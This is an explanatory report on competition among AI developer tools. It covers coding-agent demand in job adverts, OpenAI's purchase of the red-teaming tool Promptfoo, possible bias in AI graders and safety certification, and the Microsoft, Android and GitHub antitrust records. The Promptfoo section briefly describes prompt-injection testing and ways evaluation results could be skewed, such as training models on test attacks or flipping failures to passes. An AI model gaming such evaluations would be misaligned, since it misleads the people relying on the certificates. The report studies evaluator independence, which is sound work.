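Job adverts mention AI skills in general far more often than a particular coding agent. Corvi Careers' *AI job trends* found an AI-related term in 35.6% of 66,517 adverts for software and data jobs. KDnuggets' *The AI Skills That Actually Show Up in Job Postings Right Now* cites a finding from the job site Dice that the share of US technology adverts requiring AI skills rose from 15% in January 2024 to 75% by mid-2026. Corvi's figure is lower partly because it doesn't count the word "AI" on its own. Corvi also warns that an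 advert may mention a product that the job doesn't require.

Named products are a small part of this demand. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, found that general terms such as "AI" were far more common than narrower ones. About a quarter of adverts mentioning AI didn't make clear how the employer would use it, according to HR Dive's report on the same research.

The clearest counts of jobs naming Claude Code come from Britain. IT Jobs Watch's *Claude Code Job Trends* (2026) found 8 permanent jobs in the six months to 27 January, and its *Claude Code Contract Job Trends in the UK excluding London* (2026) found 17 contract jobs in the six months to 13 June. Other counts cover different products and places. Thunderbit's *AI Fluency Hiring Demand Jumps 24% to 36%* counted product names in a monthly thread of job adverts on Hacker News, a site popular with programmers,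 and Jobsdb ranked the AI tools named in Hong Kong adverts.

| Adverts | Products named | Source |
|---|---|---|
| UK permanent jobs, six months to January 2026 | Claude Code: 8 adverts (0.013%) | IT Jobs Watch |
| UK contract jobs outside London, six months to June 2026 | Claude Code: 17 adverts (0.067%) | IT Jobs Watch |
| Hacker News, May 2026 | Claude: 18 mentions; Claude Code: 11; Cursor: 8; Copilot: 6 | Thunderbit |
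| Hong Kong, January–September 2025 | ChatGPT most often, then Copilot | Jobsdb |
| More than 360,000 adverts, late 2025 to mid-2026 | ChatGPT: 6% | KDnuggets |

Demand for Claude Code skills has probably grown since the British counts. An August 2026 search on IT Jobs Watch, *226 to 250 of 774 Claude Code Jobs in the UK*, matched 774 live adverts. That is far more than the earlier counts, but the difference doesn't measure growth because a text search can include adverts that the site's skill counts would leave out. In Australia, Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reported that mentions of Claude on the job site SEEK rose 274% in a quarter, while mentions of Gemini rose 156%. The percentage alone doesn't show how many adverts mentioned Claude, since a 274% rise could be from 50 to 187 or from 5,000 to 18,700.

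Some employers treat the leading coding agents as interchangeable. Corvi Careers' *What employers expect software engineers to do with AI* (2026) quotes two adverts that list Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code together, and one adds "or similar". But another advert, for work on a lending platform, names only Claude Code. An applicant who knows Codex well could reasonably apply for most of these jobs, which limits how much an AI company gains from being listed.

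AI companies' own recruitment can also distort counts of how often job adverts mention their tools. Skilark (2026) found 245 mentions of "Claude" in February among the adverts it studied, mostly in Anthropic's own. It also warned that programmers often adopt coding agents before their employers add them to job descriptions, so a low count doesn't mean that few people use them.

A supplier's name can still become a common requirement. Oxylabs' *The Skills That Survive America's Job Market Turbulence* (2026) examined about 850,000 US technology adverts from January 2025 to March 2026. AWS appeared in 30%, Microsoft's Azure in 24% and Git in 21%. The ten most common tools included no coding agents, though Oxylabs' categories may not have covered them. Companies spend years building systems on one cloud service and need people who know it. They may have less reason to specify an agent they can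 quickly replace. Lightcast's *Tracking the Agentic AI Explosion in Jobs* found that adverts mentioning ChatGPT fell over a year in which demand for AI agent skills rose quickly.

These counts don't separate the effect of owning a tool from the popularity of an AI product. Cursor is the best case for separating them, because job adverts already mentioned it before SpaceX bought it. If SpaceX's ownership affected hiring, adverts that mention Cursor might start to ask for experience with Grok more often than adverts that mention similar editors. The new name, Grok Build, would complicate the comparison, since an employer could mention Grok only to identify the editor.

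### AI in job interviews

Some employers now expect applicants to use AI in interviews. In June 2025, the design software company Canva announced that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use tools such as Copilot, Cursor and Claude in technical interviews. Dataford's *The State of the Tech Job Market in 2026* (2026), based on more than 231,000 interview-practice sessions, reports that interviews increasingly test whether candidates can use AI and check its output. Outside programming, the Swiss bank UBS has added questions about AI to its graduate interviews, according to The Nightly's *SEEK data reveals AI boom could create more entry level jobs*.

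An interview can favour one product even if the job advert doesn't. If a candidate has practised only with Codex and the employer's test website provides only Claude, the candidate may lose several minutes learning its commands, which could matter in a one-hour test. An employer can avoid this by letting candidates bring the agent they know, if it is willing to compare work done with different models.

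An AI company that owned the test website could make its own agent the default and introduce it to many programmers when they have a strong reason to learn it. None of the main purchases since 2025 gave the buyer such a website. Cursor comes closest, because an employer could ask candidates to work in that editor.

### Choosing an agent to do the work

Employers can also give work to an AI agent instead of hiring someone. So far, demand for programmers has grown alongside coding agents. Indeed Hiring Lab found that US software development adverts rose by almost 15% after Claude Code's launch in February 2025, while adverts for all jobs fell by 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the increase between May 2025 and May 2026. Agents may have made experienced programmers more valuable, but a general recovery in technology hiring could also explain this pattern.

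A large company usually chooses an agent through its purchasing department. Constantin (2026), in *Uber gives more than 30,000 staff OpenAI's ChatGPT Work agent*, reports that Uber first tested the product with 1,000 people, months after its chief technology officer had called for an end to overspending on AI. The trial gives Uber its own evidence about cost and quality, which makes the defaults in other companies' software less important to its choice. After the purchase, though, the agent becomes the default for more than 30,000 people, most of whom had no part in the decision.

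Smaller customers are more likely to find agents through a marketplace or a code-hosting site. In October 2025, GitHub announced that paying Copilot customers would be able to assign work to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, can therefore earn subscription revenue even when a customer prefers a rival's agent, so it has less reason to exclude rivals.

GitHub could still favour Copilot in the order of its agent menu. Suppose a tennis club's booking page shows the wrong day, and the club's programmer reports the fault on GitHub, which offers five agents with one already selected. She may accept that agent because the repair is small and comparing all five would take longer than checking the result. If the same agent is preselected for every fault, it could end up doing most of the club's maintenance without the programmer or the club having chosen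 it.

Buying a developer tool could directly affect which people or AI agents get work. If regulators approve OpenAI's purchase of Pierre, OpenAI will own a code host designed for AI agents and could make Codex the default there. Pierre is much smaller than GitHub, and many of its customers may connect their own agents rather than pick one on the site. The effect would depend on how much of Pierre's work comes from people who do pick one there.

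## Who tests AI products, and who owns the testing tools

Before a business buys an AI product, it may want evidence that the product is safe and reliable, regardless of the installers' credentials. Testers usually use software to gather that evidence, and AI developers have begun to acquire this software. An owner that could influence the results might make its own products look safer than they are, or make a rival's look worse.

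### From a standard to a certificate

Suppose a company sells tennis clubs an AI assistant that answers members' questions. It wants a certificate confirming that members can't talk the assistant into refunds the club hasn't approved. A standard sets this requirement. A test method makes it measurable, for example by allowing at most 35 of 1,000 attempts to succeed. A tool writes the attempts, sends them to the assistant and grades its replies. A tester sets up the tool and checks its results. A certification body, an insurer or a customer then decides whether to accept them.

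The same company can make an AI product, test it and own the testing tools. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outsiders are right to distrust AI companies that are "checking their own homework". They also found no generally accepted criteria detailed enough to use for auditing the most capable AI systems. When standards are vague, testers may measure only what a tool's preset tests cover, which gives the tool's owner more influence.

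### OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo

Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. Its software attacks an AI product to find weaknesses. Programmers call this red teaming. For example, the software might hide an instruction in a document to see whether an agent reading it follows the instruction.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it would buy Promptfoo. By then, more than 350,000 developers had used Promptfoo and 130,000 were using it each month, according to Webster and D'Angelo's *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. Its users included teams at over a quarter of Fortune 500 companies. OpenAI didn't disclose the price, but Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) cites an earlier valuation of $119 million.

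Webster and D'Angelo promised that Promptfoo would stay open source and keep supporting "a diverse range of providers and models". OpenAI said it would continue to develop the open-source version. Neither announcement includes a promise to keep rivals' test results away from the people who build OpenAI's models.

Promptfoo still works with models from Anthropic, Google and Mistral. The clearest change is that more of OpenAI's customers now have a reason to use it. In June OpenAI said it was closing its testing product, Evals, and recommended Promptfoo instead. It also pointed Codex users to a plug-in that helps them write Promptfoo tests. Customers who move can keep their tests in a file alongside their code, which makes them less dependent on OpenAI's website.

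OpenAI also planned to build Promptfoo into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents inside businesses. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Accenture, Capgemini and two other consultancies help businesses install Frontier. With Promptfoo built in, Frontier would test the agents automatically and keep records that a business could use to show it had followed the rules. A business could therefore get its agents, their tests and the compliance records from OpenAI. The tests could find many faults before customers do, but they would be closer to a manufacturer's own checks than to independent certification.

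In two other deals in 2025, OpenAI hired the team behind Context.ai, and Anthropic hired the founders and most of the staff of Humanloop. Both start-ups had sold tools for evaluating AI products and then shut them down, so customers lost two independent suppliers. OpenAI's purchases of Statsig and Neptune are less relevant because those companies' tools serve other purposes.

### Preset tests

Promptfoo's *Red Team Plugins* lists 157 plug-ins in six categories. Each plug-in is a model trained to write attacks on a particular kind of weakness. A tester with little time will probably choose from this list, so Promptfoo's owner could favour its own products by adding tests that rivals' products tend to fail and neglecting tests that its own would fail.

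Testers can protect themselves by writing their own tests. Promptfoo's open-source licence offers limited protection, because many plug-ins run only on Promptfoo's servers. These include the tests for harmful content, bias, and medical or financial advice. Outsiders can see the attacks these plug-ins generate but can't inspect the models used to generate them.

An owner could also train its products on the attacks. The products would then do better on the test than on attacks they hadn't seen. Brundage and colleagues want AI developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's test material without permission. A developer that runs the test service would find it especially hard to prove it had kept that promise.

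### What counts as a pass

Judging whether an assistant has promised a refund often requires some understanding of language, so Promptfoo can use an AI model as the grader. For red-team tests, Promptfoo's *About the Grader* named OpenAI's GPT-5 as the default in May 2026. According to Promptfoo's *Model-graded metrics*, the default for other tests depends on which company's models the user can access, so an Anthropic customer may get an Anthropic grader. The sale probably didn't cause the preference for OpenAI's models, since an older copy of Promptfoo's documentation already gives GPT-4 as the default.

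A small bias in the grader could decide who gets a certificate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two assistants each give in to 40 of the 1,000 refund attempts. One runs on an OpenAI model and the other on Claude. An OpenAI grader misses 20% of the first assistant's failures and 10% of the second's:

OpenAI-based assistant: 40 × 0.8 = 32 recorded failures

Claude-based assistant: 40 × 0.9 = 36 recorded failures

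With a limit of 35, only the OpenAI-based assistant passes, although the two are equally easy to fool. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model might miss mistakes that it tends to make itself. Testers can check for this bias by having people grade a sample of the same answers.

In one common kind of Promptfoo test, if the grader returns a score but no verdict and the tester hasn't set a minimum, any score above zero passes, even 0.1 out of 1. Promptfoo explains how to set a stricter limit. This default doesn't favour OpenAI's products over others, but a customer who sees only the pass rate could think a product is better than it is.

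### Seeing rivals' failures

A record of the attacks that fooled a rival's product would be useful to an AI company. It could warn customers about the weakness or avoid it in its own models. Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy* describes where a red-team test sends the product's answers for grading:

| User's set-up | Who receives the answers |
|---|---|
| No OpenAI key and no Codex or ChatGPT login | Promptfoo |
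| OpenAI key or ChatGPT login | OpenAI, through the user's own account |
| Another company's model chosen as grader | That company |
| Promptfoo's enterprise version on the user's own network | Nobody outside the user's company |

A company that uses only Claude and keeps Promptfoo's default settings sends its test questions and its product's answers to Promptfoo, which OpenAI bought. It can avoid most of this by choosing another grader, but the plug-ins that run only on Promptfoo's servers still need to connect to them. There is no evidence that OpenAI has used this material against a rival. Still, a cautious competitor might stop using Promptfoo for unreleased products, just as it might leave Statsig.

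### Auditors in Gujarat

A certificate can also mislead because the tester wants to please the company that pays. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution.

According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of public policy, the two-year experiment covered 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and moved 233 to a new one, in which they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool. Independent agencies repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year auditors earned a bonus for accuracy.

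Under the old system, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the true share was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

The experiment can't show how much of this improvement came from the common pool, because the researchers introduced random assignment and repeat measurements at the same time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a shared fund for evaluations. If each company could still choose its own evaluator, the fund would lack random assignment, an important part of the Gujarat design.

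An AI company that owns a testing tool is like a plant owner that makes the instruments for measuring both its own pollution and its competitors'. A biased tool can mislead an honest tester, and it affects everyone who uses it. Paying an auditor is a less close comparison, because a plant can reward its auditor's favourable report with more work, while OpenAI has no such influence over a tester who downloads Promptfoo for free.

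Assigning auditors at random would not fix errors from a faulty instrument that they all used. Repeating the measurements would help if the second tester used a different instrument. For AI products, that instrument could be Inspect, an open-source testing tool from Britain's AI Security Institute.

A tester who wants to please a client doesn't need a biased tool. Promptfoo lets users change a result from fail to pass by hand to correct the grader's mistakes, and a dishonest tester could use this feature to hide real failures. The Gujarat results therefore support checking testers' work, whoever owns their software.

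### Rules on testers' independence

Illinois has the strictest American rule on outside audits. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers of the most capable models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. California and New York require such developers only to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

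The Illinois rule would stop Promptfoo from auditing OpenAI, its owner. It wouldn't clearly stop Promptfoo from auditing Anthropic, because it bans auditors from having a financial interest in the company they audit, not in its competitors. The rule also doesn't mention who owns the auditor's software, so an auditor unconnected to OpenAI could use Promptfoo's software to test OpenAI's models.

The audit may involve little product testing, because its main purpose is to check whether a company has met the Act's requirements, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks and following it. The auditor must describe its methods, which might reveal the tools it used. But the company can remove trade secrets from the published report, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to the full version.

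The European Union's AI Act requires an outside organization, called a notified body, to assess whether some high-risk AI systems meet the law. The notified body must be independent of the system's provider and the provider's competitors, so a testing firm owned by OpenAI couldn't assess a rival's system. Its subcontractors must meet the same requirement. The Act doesn't specify whether this requirement covers a tool that grades answers on its owner's servers, and it has no separate rule about who owns test software.

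General-purpose models such as GPT-6 come under different provisions. Companies can show they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. According to Brundage and colleagues, writing in January 2026, the code requires independent evaluations, at least when the company can find qualified evaluators. Meta and the Chinese developers hadn't signed it at that point.

Evaluators have also written a voluntary standard, AEF-1. SecureBio, which tests whether models could help people misuse biology, helped write it and follows it. Evaluators who follow the standard must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on a developer, and must be free to choose their own methods, which lets them avoid a developer's preferred tool. But none of the terms that Brundage and colleagues describe concerns who owns the tool an evaluator chooses.

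Brundage and colleagues would also limit how much an auditor earns from one client. Other industries often question a firm's independence once one client provides 10% or 15% of its annual fees. An auditor that specializes in the most capable models might struggle to stay below 10%, because so few companies build them.

Promptfoo's software is free, so using it would not count as a conflict under any of these limits. A more direct rule would require every certificate to name the testing tool, its owner, the model that graded the answers and the pass mark. A customer could then ask for a second test graded by another company's model.

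### Evidence of skewed certifications

There seems to be no recorded case of an AI developer using a testing tool it owns to skew a certification. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because developers and evaluators usually work under confidential contracts, and public reports often omit details another tester would need to repeat the work.

Researchers could check Promptfoo more directly by saving a set of answers from products built on several companies' models, then grading them with both the last version of Promptfoo released before the sale and the current one. If they used the same grading model each time, any difference in the grades would come from changes to Promptfoo. They could also grade the same answers with rival models and with GPT-6 Sol, Promptfoo's current OpenAI grader, and compare the results with people's judgements.

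A developer decides which evaluators get early access to its most capable models, how much they see and how long they have. This gives it more influence over the testing of those models than any testing tool could. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and warned that evaluators might soften their criticism to avoid losing access to future models.

OpenAI has begun to give some evaluators closer access. It announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards. The arrangements include a secure workplace on OpenAI's premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest and waiting periods for people who change jobs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but objected that they were getting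 less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them.

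## Court and merger records on Microsoft and Google

Long before AI companies began buying developer tools, courts and regulators examined how Microsoft and Google treated companies that relied on their software. Their records include internal emails, contracts and testimony under oath, which outside researchers rarely see. But authorities usually sue only when they have strong evidence of harm, so court cases can't show how often owners mistreat their rivals. Suppose 10 of 100 owners do so, and authorities sue the 4 with the most damaging emails. Anyone who read only the court records would find harm in every case, although 90 of the owners had done nothing wrong. Merger files are limited in a different way, because the authority has to predict what the buyer will do and gets much of its evidence from the companies and their customers.

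### Why programmers' choices protected Windows

In May 1998 the US government and a group of states sued Microsoft for illegally protecting its monopoly in operating systems for personal computers. The trial court found that Windows had more than 95% of the market for computers with Intel-compatible processors. *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001), the D.C. Circuit's ruling on Microsoft's appeal, explains how programmers' decisions helped Windows keep that share.

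Windows gives programmers thousands of ready-made routines for jobs such as drawing a box on the screen or storing data. Programmers use these routines through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Every operating system has different APIs, so a program written for Windows won't run on another system until somebody rewrites the parts that depend on Windows.

Rewriting a program for an operating system with few users is often not worth it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people would pay $50 for a program if it ran on their computers, and that 3% of them use a rival to Windows. Rewriting the program for that rival would bring in 300 more sales, worth $15,000. If the work costs $40,000, the developer won't do it. Windows then has more programs than its rival, which gives consumers another reason to choose it and developers another reason to write for it first. Windows had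 more than 70,000 programs, while IBM's OS/2 had about 2,500 at its peak. The court called this the "applications barrier to entry" and found that it protected Windows even against a better system.

Sun Microsystems' Java threatened to lower that barrier. It combined a programming language, a set of routines and a runtime called the Java Virtual Machine (JVM). A program that relied only on Java's routines could run on any computer with a Java runtime. If Java cut the cost of reaching the smaller system from $40,000 to $5,000, the developer in the example would gain $10,000 by reaching it. In May 1995 Netscape agreed to include Sun's runtime with every copy of Navigator, then the leading web browser, which would put Java on many Windows computers.

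### The appeals court's rulings on Java

The trial judge found that Microsoft had acted illegally toward Java in four ways. The appeals court agreed about three of them.

The court disagreed about Microsoft's own JVM. Java programs designed for either Microsoft's runtime or Sun's didn't work with the other, but Microsoft's ran Java programs faster on Windows. The court held that even a monopolist may sell a product that is incompatible with its rivals', unless the harm to competition outweighs the benefits of the design. It found that the JVM had no anticompetitive effect by itself. By the same reasoning, a court would be unlikely to object if Anthropic made Bun faster in a way that helped only Claude Code.

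In its "First Wave" agreements, Microsoft gave dozens of software companies technical help and information about Windows, and they agreed to make Microsoft's Java virtual machine (JVM) the default in their programs. The D.C. Circuit ruled that the default clauses were illegal. The contracts didn't forbid Sun's JVM, but the court accepted that they were exclusive in practice. The companies' products reached millions of people, and Microsoft had already restricted the distribution of Navigator, Sun's main route onto Windows computers. Microsoft offered no legitimate reason for the clauses. The court did not object to the generous technical help itself.

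The court also ruled that Microsoft had illegally deceived Java developers. Microsoft's programming tools added special instructions to the language that only its own Windows runtime could carry out properly. Developers who chose Java so that their programs would run anywhere could therefore write Windows-only programs by accident. Selling tools that worked only with Windows would have been lawful if Microsoft had been open about it, but the company publicly denied splitting Java. In an internal email, Microsoft staff looked forward to developers using its tools "without ever realizing they are building win32-only java apps".

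A coding agent could create a similar problem. Bun has some functions that Node.js lacks. If a programmer asked for code that runs on both and Claude Code used those functions, she might not find out until she tried to switch to Node.js. This would be easier to detect than Microsoft's changes to Java, because Bun's documentation describes the functions and many of them have "Bun" in their names. There is no evidence that Anthropic has designed Claude Code to do this.

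The last ruling concerned Intel, which had developed a fast JVM that followed Sun's standards. Microsoft threatened to stop distributing Intel's technologies with Windows unless Intel stopped helping Sun with Java's multimedia features. It was also willing to withhold support from a technology made by AMD, Intel's competitor, if Intel complied. Intel complied in 1997, and the court found the threats illegal. Microsoft's power over Intel came from Windows rather than from a developer tool, much as Anthropic's power over Windsurf came from Claude.

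All three violations depended on Microsoft's monopoly. The D.C. Circuit cited earlier cases in which courts had treated 75%, 80% and 87% of a market as a predominant share. No coding agent, not even Claude Code, has clearly reached that level. American monopoly law might therefore permit an AI company to do some things it forbade Microsoft to do.

### What became of Java

The trial court had too little evidence to conclude that, without Microsoft's actions, Java and Navigator would already have brought real competition to Windows. Microsoft argued on appeal that the government had therefore failed to prove its case. The appeals court replied that the government didn't need direct proof of what would have happened, because the law also protects competitors at an early stage. Otherwise, a monopolist could escape punishment by acting before its rivals could prove themselves. The rulings are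 strong evidence of what Microsoft did, but they don't measure how many programmers it steered away from Java.

The appeals court also cancelled the trial judge's order to split Microsoft into two companies. The government then negotiated a settlement, which the district court approved in November 2002, according to *District Court Approves Settlement Between Microsoft and Federal Government*. Microsoft had to disclose some of its interfaces and could not retaliate against computer makers that promoted rival software. Massachusetts argued that the settlement was too weak, but lost in the D.C. Circuit's *Commonwealth of Massachusetts, ex rel. v. Microsoft Corporation* (2004). The appeals judges had remarked in 2001 that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry", and the settlement was approved more than seven years after Netscape's agreement with Sun.

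Java never became a common language for consumer desktop programs, although a few popular ones use it, including Minecraft and JetBrains' code editors. Sun had sued Microsoft separately over its Java licence. After they settled in 2001, Microsoft at first shipped its next system, Windows XP, without a Java runtime. Java did become one of the most widely used languages on servers, especially in banks and other large companies.

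The contrast between desktops and servers fits the idea that distribution mattered. The maker of a desktop program must consider which runtime its customers already have, but a bank that runs a program on its own servers can install any runtime it likes. Microsoft's control of Windows therefore gave it much less influence on servers. But Java also suited servers better. Early Java programs started slowly and often looked out of place on a desktop, which hardly matters for a program that runs for months without a screen. Java might have done badly on desktops even if Microsoft had shipped Sun's runtime with every copy of Windows.

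Bun and uv are mostly for programmers, who can install a runtime or package manager themselves. That makes these tools more like Java on servers, and their owners have less power over distribution than Microsoft had over consumers' computers. The owners would have more power if coding agents installed the tools and programmers rarely checked.

### Google's contracts for Android

Android, Google's phone operating system, is a closer test of how much protection an open-source licence gives. Anyone can copy and change Android's basic code, but Google's app store, the Play Store, is not open source. Most phone makers outside China need the Play Store because customers expect it.

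In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Google Android* (2026), a press release about the final judgment, the court describes three kinds of contract that the European Commission objected to:

| Contract | What the phone maker received | What it had to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution agreement | A licence for the Play Store | Installing Google Search and the Chrome browser on its phones |
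| Anti-fragmentation agreement | The chance to license the Play Store and Google Search | Selling no devices with versions of Android that Google hadn't approved |
| Revenue share agreement | Part of Google's advertising revenue | Installing no rival search service on an agreed range of devices |

Mobile networks also signed revenue share agreements.

The anti-fragmentation agreements made it very risky for manufacturers to sell devices with a fork of Android. For example, a company that sells 20 million ordinary Android phones a year might want to try selling 500,000 tablets with a fork (these numbers are invented). It could legally copy the code, but selling the tablets would put at risk its right to offer the Play Store on all 20 million phones. In 2018, the Commission found evidence that Google's terms had stopped several large manufacturers from selling devices with Amazon's fork, Fire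 OS.

The same approach could weaken the right to fork a developer tool. OpenAI can't stop anyone from copying uv, but it could offer cheaper model access only to companies that agree not to distribute a fork. There is no sign that OpenAI has done this. Such a condition would have less effect than Google's terms, because a company can switch to a rival's comparable model more easily than a phone maker could replace the Play Store.

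### The Android fine and the appeals

In July 2018 the Commission decided that the three kinds of contract formed a single strategy to protect Google's dominance in search, and fined the company about €4.34 billion. Google appealed to the EU's General Court, which in September 2022 rejected the Commission's case against the revenue share agreements but upheld the rest, and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion.

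Google appealed again and lost on 2 July 2026. According to PPC Land, the Court of Justice rejected all six of its arguments, and Google cannot appeal further. The Commission had opened its investigation in April 2015, so the case took more than 11 years. Google changed its behaviour sooner, introducing new contracts for phone makers in Europe within months of the 2018 decision.

The judges accepted that people tend to stay with apps already on their phones. As evidence, the Commission had compared Android and Windows phones in 2016. Google handled more than 95% of searches on Android phones, which came with Google Search, and less than 25% on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The difference is large, but it probably exaggerates the effect of the default, because people who bought a Windows phone were already willing to use Microsoft's products, and few people owned one.

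Google argued that people used its search engine because it was better, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google hadn't shown that quality or users' preferences alone explained their behaviour. It also held that the Commission doesn't always have to work out what would have happened without the contracts. As in the Microsoft case, the judges decided whether the company's conduct was likely to restrict competition, not how much it changed people's choices. A contract can therefore be illegal even if most customers would have chosen the same product without it. The small effect of Europe's choice screens suggests that most people there did prefer Google.

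The ruling on the anti-fragmentation agreements is harder to check in this way because, if phone makers don't develop forks, there are no sales to show whether customers would have bought them.

### Why the Commission let Microsoft buy GitHub

On 4 June 2018, six weeks before the Android decision, Microsoft agreed to buy GitHub, a code host with more than 28 million registered users, for $7.5 billion. The European Commission cleared the deal without conditions on 19 October and published its reasons in *Case M.8994* (2018). The decision offers a rare chance to compare a regulator's predictions about a developer tool with what the tool's new owner did.

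GitHub had 40–50% of the users of code-hosting services and Microsoft's own services had 5–10%, according to a survey supplied by the companies. The Commission was not very worried about the overlap, because GitHub's customers hardly considered Microsoft an alternative and were more likely to mention the hosts GitLab and Bitbucket.

The more relevant concern was that Microsoft could use GitHub to promote its other products. It might connect its programming tools and its cloud service, Azure, more closely to GitHub, while making rivals' products work less well there. The Commission applied the same three-part foreclosure test that the CMA uses. It concluded that Microsoft would have neither the ability nor the incentive to foreclose its rivals, for several reasons:

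- Customers could leave easily. With Git, each programmer normally has a full copy of a project's code and history, and many GitHub users already visited GitLab or Bitbucket.
- Customers said they would leave. All those with an opinion told the Commission that if Microsoft favoured its own tools, their programmers would move to another host or stay without adopting Microsoft's tools.
- Microsoft wanted programmers' trust. It hoped that owning GitHub would improve its reputation with younger programmers who preferred open-source software. Its internal documents mentioned no plan to restrict rivals.
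- GitHub couldn't easily target a rival. Microsoft could shut down the APIs through which other companies' tools used GitHub, but this would also have broken tools that its own customers needed.

Even Google, whose cloud services compete with Azure, told the Commission that Microsoft "would not undermine the open nature of GitHub".

The evidence was reasonable in 2018, but some of it was weak. Customers were predicting their own behaviour, and people who say they would leave may stay if the change is gradual. The internal documents were also of limited value, because companies can change their plans and Microsoft had not yet built the product that would matter most.

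### GitHub's record since 2018

The main prediction has held up well. GitHub still works with other companies' programming tools and cloud services, and GitLab and Bitbucket still compete with it. GitHub had more than 180 million users by late 2025, so Microsoft's ownership didn't drive most programmers away.

In 2019 GitHub launched GitHub Actions, its own tool for building and testing code automatically, and many open-source projects gave up independent services such as Travis CI. Convenience was one reason, but Travis CI also restricted its free service in 2020, so GitHub was not responsible for all of the switching. The Commission had expected customers to resist tools that Microsoft connected closely to GitHub, but many accepted Actions because it was useful and already part of GitHub.

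The Commission had noted that anyone could fork GitHub's code editor, Atom, if Microsoft stopped supporting it. GitHub closed Atom in 2022, and volunteers made a fork called Pulsar, but it has attracted far fewer programmers than Microsoft's editor, Visual Studio Code. The right to fork preserved Atom's code but didn't keep it an important competitor, although Atom was already losing users before it closed.

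The Commission could hardly have foreseen Copilot, which GitHub introduced in 2021. Its first version used an OpenAI model trained partly on public code from GitHub. Other companies could train on the same code, as the Commission had expected, so Microsoft didn't foreclose them. Copilot still had the advantage of a place inside the most popular code host and Microsoft's own editor, but it later lost its lead to Claude Code.

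Microsoft has also made GitHub less independent. When GitHub's chief executive announced his departure in August 2025, Microsoft moved GitHub's leadership into the division that develops its AI products. In November 2025 the Zig programming language project moved to another host, complaining partly about GitHub's promotion of Copilot. Projects can leave GitHub, as Zig did, but few of its size have followed.

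### Rival agents on GitHub

GitHub began admitting competing agents on 4 February 2026, when it made Claude and Codex available to Copilot Pro+ and Enterprise subscribers (GitHub, 2026). Three weeks later it extended access to the Pro and Business plans (GitHub, 2026). Customers don't need another subscription, and during the trial period each job used one "premium request" from their Copilot allowance.

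GitHub's *Pick your agent* explains that customers can give several agents the same task and compare their answers. This is nearly the opposite of foreclosure, since it helps customers notice when a rival's agent is better. GitHub also said it was working with Google, Cognition and xAI to add their agents. By October, GitHub (2026) was promoting customers' ability to choose models and where agents run.

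Copilot had a head start, however. From May 2025, programmers could assign it a task directly from GitHub's list of reported problems, which was the most convenient method. They couldn't do the same with Claude or Codex until about nine months later, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents could work on copies of the code and connect to GitHub in other ways during that time.

Microsoft may have opened GitHub to rival agents partly because Copilot was falling behind. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s’insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) reports that GitHub was adding its own agent features to more stages of software development while trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. A company whose own agent is behind has more to lose by excluding the agents its customers prefer. GitHub's openness in 2026 is therefore weaker evidence of what it would do if Copilot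 were the best agent.

Agents could also make GitHub harder to leave. Reported problems and pull requests are harder to move to another host than code, but in 2018 the Commission gave them little weight because only a small fraction of programmers used them. Agents now receive assignments through those reports and submit their work as pull requests. A company that has used agents on GitHub for two years may have a large record there of what they tried and why people rejected it. The company could move its code in an afternoon, but recreating that record would take longer.

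### GitHub's data

The Commission was less successful at predicting the value of data. It considered whether Microsoft might keep GitHub's data from competitors, and concluded that none of the data was likely to be an important advantage. Microsoft said it had no definite plans for some of the data and didn't see what value that data could add. Most competitors who replied didn't consider any of GitHub's data essential to their work.

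In *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), GitHub announced that from 24 April 2026 it would train AI models on customers' instructions to Copilot, Copilot's answers and the surrounding code. The change applies to the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless a customer opts out, but not to business accounts. GitHub can share the data with Microsoft, but promises not to give it to outside model makers for their own training.

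Microsoft thus has data that its competitors can't get from GitHub, and the data appears to be useful. According to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*, GitHub's product chief said that training on data from Microsoft's employees had led programmers to accept more of the model's suggestions. Because GitHub made sharing the default, it will probably get data from many people who never look at the setting.

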